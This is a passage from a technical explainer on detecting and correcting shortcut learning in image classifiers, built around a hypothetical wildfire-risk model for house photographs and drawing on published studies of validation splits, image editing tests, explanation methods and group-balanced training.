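House photographs have the same problem. Two houses 20 metres apart appear in each other's 42-metre squares, and a random split can put one in training and the other in the test. Keeping training and test houses at least 60 metres apart removes the shared pixels, because squares centred that far apart cannot overlap. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), a study of Alpine habitats, uses blocks about 1.5 kilometres wide. It also keeps training patches at least 128 metres from the area where it tests the model on images from another year, and loses about 9% of the labelled area as a result. A gap of this size prevents shared pixels, but houses on either side may still be alike.

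### Whether holding out places is too pessimistic

Some statisticians think that spatial hold-out gives the wrong estimate of a map's accuracy. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, point out that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over every square on it. Many of those squares are close to a training point, where the map is more accurate, and a test that uses only distant squares leaves them out. A fresh random sample of squares from the whole map gives an unbiased estimate, however much neighbouring squares resemble each other.

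Researchers compared ways of estimating a model's error on part of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error. They drew 500 training points, tested a model by several methods, and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points. Random hold-out was nearly unbiased when the points were spread across the region, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both kinds of spatial hold-out overstated the error.

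The central African forest data are strongly clustered because they come from logging concessions separated by large unsampled areas. Wadoux and colleagues' own results therefore suggest that the $R^2$ of 0.53 was too high for that map, though the near-zero $R^2$ beyond 100 kilometres would be too low for squares beside a surveyed plot.

Supporters of spatial hold-out reply, in part, that they are asking a different question. Kattenborn and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a finished map within the sampled area from a method's ability to work on new sites, and recommend spatial hold-out only for the second. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that most projects fall between these extremes. They propose choosing held-out points so that their distances from the training points match the distances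 the model will face in use. They reran the Amazon experiment with more ways of choosing the points and found that ordinary spatial hold-out tested the model at much longer distances than it would face in use, except when it had to predict for a separate region.

Developers can also keep the test cases they have and weight them. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, estimate the error in use as

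$$\hat{R} = \sum_i w_i L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the error on test case $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. They choose the weights so that the test cases match the area of use in distance from the training data and in conditions such as climate. Suppose a model is right on 90% of houses within a kilometre of a training house and 70% of those further away. If 80% of an insurer's customers live within a kilometre, the expected accuracy is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 86\%$.

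In Brenning and Suesse's simulations, both random and spatial hold-out could give badly biased results, and weighting removed most of the bias. Weighting works only if the test set includes some cases like those the model will be used on, so weighting houses from one county cannot show how well the model would work in a different landscape.

Wadoux and colleagues are right about average accuracy for an insurer that will only score houses in the county it sampled. But a model that follows the branch rule can also have high average accuracy, so the insurer needs the two-by-two table as well, whichever way it splits the data. A test meant to find shortcuts can underestimate accuracy somewhat with little harm, provided that nobody presents the lower figure as the expected accuracy in the sampled county.

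### Cues that escape these tests

Testing on held-out places misses any cue that also works in those places, as some cues in the COVID-19 X-rays do. The two-by-two table can reveal such a cue, but only if someone has already thought to check for it.

All three tests therefore miss a cue that nobody suspects and that predicts the label in every place. For example, concrete driveways might darken with age, and older houses might be more dangerous in every county. A model that grades houses by driveway colour would then do well in each held-out place. It would rate an old house with a new roof and a cleared yard as too dangerous, but no one would think to group the test houses by driveway colour.

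Mistakes in the expert's grades can hide a model's reliance on a cue, even a suspected one. If a tired expert judged houses by their trees, a model that does the same will match the wrong labels, and the table will show those matches as successes. A slow regrading should therefore include houses from all four groups, because the houses mislabelled this way are in the groups where the branch and the label seem to agree.

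## Tests that alter the image or read the model's internals

If a developer suspects that a model grades houses by the colour of their driveways, the quickest check is to recolour the driveway in a photograph and score the house again. Comparing real houses gives weaker evidence, because houses with dark driveways also differ from the rest in age and upkeep. Recolouring only tests a cue the developer already suspects. Methods that read the model's internals can suggest which cues to check, but their output looks more reliable than it is.

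### Hiding part of the image

The simplest edit is to black out part of the image. Training a new model on blacked-out images shows whether the remaining pixels can predict the label, as in the study where a model predicted roof features even with each building hidden. Blacking out parts only at test time shows how an existing model's predictions change. However, if the model saw no black areas in training, the change may be partly a response to the black area itself rather than to the missing content.

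In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 chest X-rays to test how hiding parts of an image affects a network's performance. They trained one network on complete images and four on images that hid either the lungs or everything else, using the lungs' exact outline or a rectangle around them. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the network trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible.

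The 0.47 is weaker evidence of shortcut learning than the good results without lungs. The fluid lies between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the lung's outline may cut it off, and the same network reached 0.91 when it received the whole rectangle around the lungs. Networks trained and tested with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident identified only two of the 35 cases of disease in a sample of images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible.

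Sourget and colleagues repeated the test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc with that of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78, while those trained and tested without it reached 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask. The networks therefore seemed to be using the right part of the image.

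However, when the researchers slightly enlarged the masks for only one class of test images, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, which normally matches the size of the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the test showed that a model can use the wrong feature even when it uses the right region.

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed skin lesions from photographs in three steps and trained new networks at each step. They blacked out the inside of the lesion, then covered its border with a rectangle, then enlarged the rectangle to hide about 70% of the picture. The networks' overall AUC stayed above 0.67 at every step, which was the score of 157 German dermatologists on a different set of complete images. Networks trained on entirely black images scored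 0.50, so the training procedure alone did not produce the higher scores.

The last step did not completely hide the lesion's size, because lesions too big for the standard rectangle got a larger one, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the networks used traces of how the pictures were taken, but did not identify them. When they instead masked everything except the patterns that dermatologists look for, the networks did worse than those trained on the skin around the lesion.

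Masking is harder to interpret for wildfire scores, because a model that works well with the house hidden may be responding to real hazards around it. A more useful mask would cover the roof and the first five feet around the walls. If the scores hardly change, the model makes little use of the features the expert checks first.

### Erasing, adding or moving the cue

A mask shows that some cue exists outside the hidden area. To test a particular cue, a developer can add it to images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a "spurious score". For a cue associated with class $j$, it is

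$$P(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the cue added} \mid \text{model did not predict } j \text{ without it}).$$

If a model graded 100 roofs high-risk, and 90 of those grades change to low-risk when solar panels are pasted onto the roofs, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as proof that a model relied on the cue, and a score below 0.1 as proof that it did not.

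In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used a similar test on skin images. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers inserted patches into malignant test images. A ResNet-18 network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but 37% with one. Two transformers recognised 12% and 16% of the malignant lesions with patches.

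Developers can also move the object and leave the cue where it is, as in the test that moved damaged buildings into intact streets.

When erasing a large object leaves a hole, a generative model can fill it. This produces a counterfactual image, a copy of the original with one thing changed. Sourget and colleagues describe two tools that do this for medical images using diffusion models, which build an image gradually from random noise. Weng and colleagues' tool uses an automatically generated mask to mark the area to change. RadEdit uses a mask of the area to change, a mask of the area to preserve, and a written description of the change.

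Another kind of counterfactual tool searches for the smallest change to an image that reverses the model's decision, so the developer doesn't have to name a cue beforehand. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that comparing the changed image with the original reveals features the model relies on. For example, if the smallest change that moves a house from high risk to low risk is a paler driveway, driveway colour may be a shortcut.

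### A protocol for the nearest tree

To find out whether a wildfire score follows the nearest branch, a developer could edit photographs as follows:

1. Choose 60 houses in different neighbourhoods, each with a wooden deck, one small tree that stands clear of the roof, and no other tree within 12 metres.
2. Cut out the tree and its shadow, paste them back in the same place, and record the score.
3. Move the tree and its shadow so that the nearest branch is 3, 6, 9 and then 12 metres from the wall, and record the score each time.
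4. Erase the tree and its shadow and fill the gap with the surrounding lawn.
5. Put the tree back at 6 metres and replace only the wooden deck with stone paving of the same shape.
6. Ask the expert to grade the edited pictures without seeing the model's scores.

The distances have to fit within the image. If the image covers a 42-metre square with a 10-metre-wide house in the centre, there are 16 metres between the house wall and the edge. A tree with a crown 4 metres across therefore fits completely only if its nearest branch is no more than 12 metres from the wall.

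Here are invented average results for two models, on the story's scale from 0 to 3, where higher is safer:

| Edited photograph | Expert | Branch-following model | Broader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch at 3 metres | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Branch at 6 metres | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Branch at 9 metres | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Branch at 12 metres | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Tree erased | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Branch at 6 metres, deck replaced with stone | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

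The branch-following model's score barely changes with distance up to 9 metres, then jumps by 1.5 points. This suggests a cut-off, which the developer could locate by testing more distances between 9 and 12 metres. Replacing the deck does not change this model's score, although it raises the expert's grade by 0.8.

The expert's grades are needed for comparison because a branch near the wall is a real hazard, so a good model's score should improve somewhat as the tree moves away. The model is at fault if its score changes much more than the expert's grade, or doesn't change when the deck is replaced.

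Moving the tree also changes the distance to the nearest branch without changing the amount of greenery in the picture, whereas erasing it changes both. In the table, erasing the tree raises the branch-following model's score only 0.1 above its value at 12 metres, so the model responds mostly to the tree's position.

This test needs far fewer houses than a search for real conflicting cases, because it compares each house with itself. If the change in score varies between houses with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average over 60 houses is accurate to within about 0.13 points. In the earlier example, finding 96 real conflicting cases took about 1,600 graded photographs.

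### Traces of the edit and unnatural scenes

The main weakness of these tests is that the model may respond to the editing itself. A pasted tree can have a sharp outline or a slightly different grain from the lawn around it, and the recompression experiments showed that networks can detect differences too faint for people to see. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) gives the risk of new artefacts as one reason to avoid editing medical images.

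Step 2 of the protocol controls for these editing traces. Pasting the tree back where it was leaves the same outline without changing the scene. If this raises the score by 0.1 and moving the tree raises it by 1.6, editing traces can't account for most of the change. If pasting the tree back raises the score by 1.0, the developer needs a better editing method. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as a similar control when they swapped text markers.

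An invisible edit can also produce an unnatural scene, such as a tree growing out of a driveway. To test whether this affects the score, the developer can move the tree around the house at a constant distance. The nearest branch is as close as before, so the score should stay about the same. Pasting the tree back in its original position doesn't test for this because the scene is unchanged. The expert can also mark pictures that look impossible, and the developer can leave them out.

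Generative models may also change more than the developer intended. If most decks in the generator's training photographs have firewood beside them, removing a deck may remove the firewood too. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in COVID-19 X-rays, where adjusting the number that represented the patient's position in the model sometimes changed how the lungs looked. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area prevents unintended changes there, but not within the edited area.

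The developer can avoid editing images by using real photographs of the same house before and after a change. For example, a yearly aerial survey will include houses whose owners felled a tree between two flights. The season, the camera and the rest of the garden may have changed too, so the developer should compare the change in these houses' scores with the change for neighbouring houses that kept their trees.

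### What a heatmap can and can't show

A heatmap needs only the trained model and one image, and gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the output. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and shares it out backwards through the network. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

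If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the model's output. SHAP, which Sourget and colleagues used, instead hides patches of the image in many combinations and calculates each patch's share of the change in output.

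Heatmaps can expose a shortcut that has its own location in the image. In the chest X-rays, SHAP highlighted pacemakers when the network predicted an enlarged heart. In the eye images, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, but that didn't show whether the network used the cup or only the size of the disc.

Tree distance is a harder case, because distance is a relation between two places and a heatmap gives a separate number to each place. Suppose one model deducts a point if a branch is within 11 metres of the house, and another deducts a point if there is a tree anywhere in the picture. For a house with one tree at 5 metres, both models deduct a point. A heatmap can assign the whole point to the tree's pixels in both cases, so the two maps may be identical. If the developer moves the tree in the picture to 12 metres, the first model's score rises by a point and the second's doesn't change.

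When a heatmap highlights a tree, the model may be responding to the tree's colour, size or shadow. A house with no trees may get the top score because it has none, and then the heatmap has no object to highlight.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Checking only a few heatmaps can miss a shortcut that the model uses on other images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The software computes a heatmap for each image, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them by similarity. It estimates the number of distinct clusters from a gap in the eigenvalues, a set of numbers calculated from the similarities. A person then examines the clusters and decides what the heatmaps in each one have in common.

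Delzer and Bender give a simple example using handwritten zeros, half red and half white. The heatmaps form two clusters, one for zeros the network classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape. Clustering heatmaps doesn't require a list of suspected cues. Researchers also used it to discover a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

A copyright tag always appears in the same corner, but a tree can stand on any side of a house. Heatmaps of trees to the north and south look different, so SpRAy might put houses that the model scored by the same rule into different clusters. Clustering relevance values from a deeper layer, where position in the picture matters less, may help. In Delzer and Bender's tests with little data, SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and on very small groups of conflicting cases, and a developer with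 3,000 photographs is likely to have both problems.

### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

In most demonstrations of heatmaps, the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the person using the heatmap doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images in two sets of X-rays and one of dog photographs. They then compared models that relied on the added cue with models that didn't.

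For the hospital tag, the researchers measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.47–0.88, depending on the heatmap method and the task, while those from models that ignored it scored 0.41–0.81. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model was using it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

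The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue:

| Explanation shown | People not told about possible cues | People told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
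| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew what to look for and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty classifier.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised the similarity measures because heatmaps of pure noise could score about as high as ideal ones. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 small models that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then used a separate classifier to predict, from one explanation at a time, which kind of model had produced it.

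With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another. Guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it was almost always right even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

This reply addresses a narrower question than a developer would ask. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same planted cue and 70 without it, but a developer with one wildfire model and an unknown cue has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information exists, but nobody can yet extract it for a cue that has not first been planted in other models.

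### Probing for a named concept

The concept scores in the user study came from a method called TCAV. The developer supplies images with and without a named cue, such as solar panels, and runs them through the encoder. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of encoder outputs, and its weights give a direction $v$ that represents panels. The model's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v,$$

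where $a$ is the encoder's output for one photograph, $f(a)$ is the score, and the gradient measures how much the score changes when each number in $a$ increases slightly. If the head is a weighted sum, the gradient is just the list of weights, so $S$ is the same for every photograph.

TCAV can test the model's use of distance more directly than a heatmap can. The developer could use houses with near trees as one set and houses with far trees as the other. If the houses with near trees also have more canopy cover, $v$ will represent both distance and cover, so the sets should match in canopy cover. They should also match in the expert's grade. Delzer and Bender recommend taking both sets from the same class, because otherwise the direction includes real features that differ between classes.

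The separating classifier's accuracy shows only that the encoder's numbers contain information about the concept. The head may not use that information, so the developer also needs $S$. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, and gave no false alarms, but it missed the blurred background even when they named it.

Once the developer has a direction, removing it from the encoder's output is a possible repair. A method called P-ClArC replaces $a$ with

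$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - \bar a)\big)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar a$ is the average output for images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the head can't use that direction to distinguish houses. A related method, RR-ClArC, retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to $v$.

Delzer and Bender caution that removing a direction works well only if it is nearly at right angles to the directions of the real features, which small datasets often don't guarantee. Even if the directions were exactly at right angles, removal would suit solar panels but not trees, because trees are a real hazard.

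### Scoring and muting neurons

Le and colleagues looked for the cue in individual neurons, the units that produce the encoder's numbers. Their neuron score requires a mask of the cue in each image. For each neuron, they made a heatmap, kept only its brightest area $b$, and measured what share of that area fell inside the mask $m$, averaged over 50 images:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

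In the skin-image network, the neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded mostly to the coloured patch and others mostly to the lesion, while those in between switched between the two depending on the image. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 only raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised it to 51%, or 56% with those neurons disconnected. In transformers, the researchers found it harder to identify neurons that represented only the cue.

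Ahsan and colleagues tried to separate such mixed neurons with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts the encoder's output into a longer list of numbers, most of them near zero, and then reconstructs the output from that list. Ideally, each number in the list represents one thing. They calculated each number's correlation with the presence of the cue, set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero, and passed the resulting reconstruction to the unchanged head.

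With 25 labelled images per group (each combination of cue and class), muting raised a ResNet-50 network's worst-group accuracy on skin images from 33.5% to 74.9%, while retraining the last layer with the same labels lowered it to 20.6%. With 200 images per group, the two methods were nearly equal, at 74.8% for muting and 73.0% for retraining. On AlexNet, an older network, muting reached only 58.9% with 200 images per group, compared with 66.1% for retraining.

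These results are encouraging for small labelled sets, but each group had only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Accuracy stayed roughly level until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the numbers, which they take as a sign that the cue and the real features are well separated. They don't report a comparison with muting randomly chosen numbers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

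### Searching without naming the cue

Neuron scores and the sparse autoencoder both require a known cue. Müller and colleagues look for unknown cues with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into 10 or 32 numbers and redraws it from them. The software ranks the numbers by how much they differ between classes and how useful they are for predicting the label. A person then looks at pictures redrawn with one number gradually increasing and decides whether what changes is a real feature or a shortcut.

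Reviewing the top three numbers was enough to find a shortcut in each of the six datasets tested. In a set of lemon photographs, for example, close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones. In celebrity portraits, the autoencoder revealed the link between the label and gender, which heatmaps had not made obvious.

This method examines the dataset, not the scoring model, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones the model uses. A short list of numbers is likely to capture large properties, such as canopy cover or image tint, and miss small ones, such as a woodpile. The results also depend on the training settings, and one number can combine several properties.

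*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches the model itself for shortcuts. The method needs labelled images that the model wasn't trained on, but nobody has to mark which ones contain a cue. For each class, the software collects one set of images that the model correctly assigned to that class and another set that it wrongly assigned there. If a model has graded both dangerous and safe houses as high-risk, a feature the two sets share, such as a nearby tree, may be the reason.

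The software looks for that shared part in the encoder's output. It learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and keeps only the part of each output $a$ that lies along them:

$$a_{\text{shortcut}} = A(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1}A^{\mathsf T}a.$$

The software chooses the directions so that the head still predicts "high risk" from the shortcut part, $a_{\text{shortcut}}$, alone, for both the correct and the incorrect cases. A penalty keeps $a_{\text{shortcut}}$ close to $a$, so that the directions stay relevant to the images. The software then retrains only the head, so that it predicts the labels well from the full output and badly from the shortcut part.

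Zheng and colleagues report that this makes models more robust on a range of datasets. The directions have no names, so a developer would have to guess what they represent by looking at the photographs with the strongest shortcut parts. The method also depends on the model's mistakes, and a model with 94% accuracy makes only about 18 on 300 houses. The retrained head may also give too little weight to trees, which can be a real hazard when they are near a house.

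### Choosing between the tests

| Method | Extra information needed | Must someone know the cue? | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking a region | Outline of the region | No | The rest of the image contains a usable cue; strong if the mask gives nothing away |
| Erasing, adding or moving a cue | Its location in each test image | Yes | The cue changes the score; strongest, if the controls work |
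| Smallest edit that reverses the decision | A generative model | No | A candidate cue |
| Heatmap | None | No, but a person must recognise it | Where the model may be responding; weak |
| SpRAy | None, but many images | No | Groups of images that the model may handle differently; weak |
| TCAV | Images with and without the cue | Yes | The score is sensitive to a direction linked to the cue; moderate |
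| Neuron score | Masks of the cue | Yes | Some neurons respond to the cue's location; weak |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25–200 images per group, marked for the cue | Yes | The model relied on the muted numbers, if worst-group accuracy rises; moderate |
| Variational autoencoder | Class labels | No | The dataset contains a possible shortcut; weak for any particular model |
| ShortcutProbe | Labelled images not used in training | No | Correct and incorrect predictions share something; moderate, but unnamed |

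A developer who doesn't yet suspect a particular shortcut could start with the variational autoencoder or ShortcutProbe, look for what the photographs they pick out have in common, and then edit that feature. If the common feature is driveway colour, recolouring 60 driveways would show whether the colour changes the score.

Faint camera traces are harder to find this way, because a person looking at the photographs can't see them. The developer can still test for them by saving the same pictures with different compression settings or adding another camera's noise, and checking whether the scores change.

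## Changing the training data and the weight of each example

If the edited photographs confirm that a wildfire score depends on the nearest branch, the developer can keep the same network and label more houses, edit or discard pictures, or give some houses more weight in training. Each of these is meant to weaken the link between the branch and the label in the training data.

### Which houses to label next

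The branch rule's result differs from the expert's label for 180 of the 3,000 houses in the set. At the proportions in the earlier two-by-two table, 120 are low-risk houses with a branch within 35 feet and 60 are high-risk houses without one. The developer can get 300 more labels.

| How the developer picks the 300 houses | Conflicting cases in the enlarged set | Labels that match the branch rule |
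|---|---|---|
| At random | about 198 of 3,300 | 94% |
| By a search in which 30% turn out to conflict | 270 of 3,300 | 91.8% |
| Conflicting cases only | 480 of 3,300 | 85.5% |

The random labels add about 18 conflicting cases and leave the link as strong as before. A model that uses roofs and decks gets 92% of the labels right. With 300 conflicting cases, the branch rule matches fewer than that, so it is no longer the best way to fit the labels. Adding 66 conflicting cases would be enough to reach that point.

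The developer can't select conflicting cases in advance, because the expert has to grade a house before anyone knows whether it conflicts. Searching canopy maps and building permits for likely candidates is more realistic. If 30% of the houses found this way conflict, labelling 300 of them yields 90 conflicting cases. Finding that many among randomly chosen houses would take 1,500 labels.

Some of the new cases have to go into the hold-out set used to choose between models. If they all go into training and the hold-out set stays random, the branch rule will still score 94% on it and be chosen.

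The search can also introduce a new shortcut. If most of the added dangerous houses come from the one town with good permit records, the model can learn to recognise that town's streets. Labelling some ordinary houses from the same town would prevent this.

### Swapping backgrounds and pasting objects

When real conflicting cases are too rare, developers can make them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set until birds and backgrounds matched in 50% of pictures instead of 95%. This changed a little under half of the 4,795 pictures and raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%. Removing every conflicting picture instead lowered it to 38.4%.

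Waterbirds is close to an ideal case for swapping because even its test pictures are composites, so the marks of pasting can't help or mislead the network. Swapping is less reliable when the test pictures are real photographs. In the building-damage study by Guo and colleagues, a classifier retrained on composites became very good at classifying composites but did not improve on real isolated buildings.

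To reduce this risk, a developer can make the marks of editing equally common at every grade, for example by cutting some trees out and pasting them back where they were. Guo and colleagues followed the same principle when they trained one of their added networks on swapped surroundings. The developer can find out whether the edited pictures helped only by testing the model on real conflicting cases.

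Edited pictures of houses often need new labels. Adding a wooden deck makes a house more dangerous, whereas changing the background behind a bird doesn't change its species. The expert therefore has to grade the edited pictures. Five versions each of 60 houses also give the model less information than 300 different houses, since the roofs and gardens repeat.

Training on synthetic pictures can change which features a model relies on, but can also lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Stylized ImageNet repaints each photograph in the standard ImageNet collection in another style, which removes the original textures. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. A network trained only on the repainted pictures does so 81.4% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs is 60.3% instead of 76.0%. Training on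 both kinds of picture keeps accuracy at 74.6%, but the network then classifies by shape only 34.7% of the time.

### Whether to outline the object exactly

A developer could also remove the surroundings from the training pictures. This takes an exact outline of each object, which costs more to draw than a box. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (Ford, Hutchison and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the outlines are worth the extra cost, using overhead images of 15 kinds of object, including ships, planes and storage tanks. One set of training pictures showed everything inside a box around the object, and the other showed only the object on a black background.

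The classifier trained on boxes was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the one trained on bare objects. On a more balanced set with only the eight most common kinds of object, the figures were 64.3% and 49.7%. Ford and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained on bare objects treated background in the test images as part of the object. Boxes and outlines worked equally well for a separate task, finding objects in a larger image.

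The test images had their usual backgrounds, so the box-trained classifier may have benefited from using the background as a shortcut. The study did not check for this by placing ships on land or planes on water. It does show that hiding the surroundings during training is risky if the model will see them in use. The tight-crop network in the building-damage study avoided this mismatch because it received cropped images in both training and use.

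### Discarding images until the groups are equal

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others. In the house set, the smallest group is the 60 dangerous houses without a nearby branch, so the developer would keep 240 houses and discard 2,760. Someone first has to label whether the cue is present in each training picture, though a canopy map could provide most of the labels for branches.

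The alternative is to keep every house and change how much each one counts. If $n$ is the number of houses, $m$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of group $g$, each house in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

A dangerous house with no nearby branch then counts 12.5 times, a safe house with a nearby branch counts 6.25 times, and every other house counts about 0.5 times.

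Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple subsampling and reweighting matched the best specialised methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more for choosing between models than for training them.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical reason to balance the groups by discarding labels, here 92% of them, instead of by weighting. It analyses classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes, and proves that discarding data can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. The most extreme of 1,410 houses is likely to be further from typical than the most extreme of 60, and the classifier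 has to shift its boundary to accommodate it. Equal group sizes remove that imbalance, but weighting does not, because the extreme house stays in the data.

A developer can also discard fewer examples. Discarding 750 of the 2,820 agreeing houses would lower the branch rule's match with the labels to 92%, as would adding 66 conflicting cases.

The choice of which houses to remove matters. The 2025 experiments by Dharmasiri and colleagues support pruning to equal groups, even when only 240 images remain, and count against keeping only the images that a model finds easy. Pruning would shrink the house set to the same size, but a wooden deck is probably harder to recognise than a waterbird, so the result may not carry over.

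Pruning has to happen before training, so a developer who removes misleading photographs afterwards should train a new model. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few training examples. The researchers deleted those examples and trained the networks for another 70 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. On all three datasets, the networks still responded to the pattern about as strongly as before. The pattern may have persisted because a network that already fits the remaining examples has little error left to correct.

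### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights treat a group as difficult because it is small. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adjust the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the highest average loss of any group:

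$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one picture. In practice, the software works through the data in small steps:

1. It gives every group the same share of attention, $q_g$.
2. It picks a training picture and calculates the loss.
3. It multiplies the share of that picture's group by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed, and rescales all the shares so that they add up to 1.
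4. It corrects the network in proportion to the group's new share, then picks another picture.

In this example, $\eta = 0.5$, which is large but makes the changes easy to follow. The loss is 1.5 on dangerous houses without a branch, 0.9 on safe houses with one, and 0.1 on each of the two large groups. After one picture from each group, the shares move from 25% each to 37%, 27%, 18% and 18%.

Like subsampling, group DRO requires someone to mark the cue on every training picture. It can also fail if the network can memorise the training set. With standard settings, the network classified all the training pictures correctly, including the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so the method had nothing left to correct. Worst-group accuracy on test pictures was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on the celebrity portraits, where ordinary training gave the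 same result.

Sagawa and colleagues prevented the memorising on Waterbirds by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, which raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Stopping training early worked about as well. Neither method is enough by itself, since ordinary training with the same strong penalty reached only 21.3%.

Even then, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which gives small groups more weight in training than their loss alone would. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this would add 0.26 for the group of 60 houses and 0.05 for a group of 1,410. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the small groups improved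 at the expense of the large ones.

A developer with a few dozen images in the smallest group can therefore use group DRO, but has to tune the penalty and $C$ on other conflicting cases. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, says the method's main weaknesses include its tendency to overfit small groups and the need to label every example.

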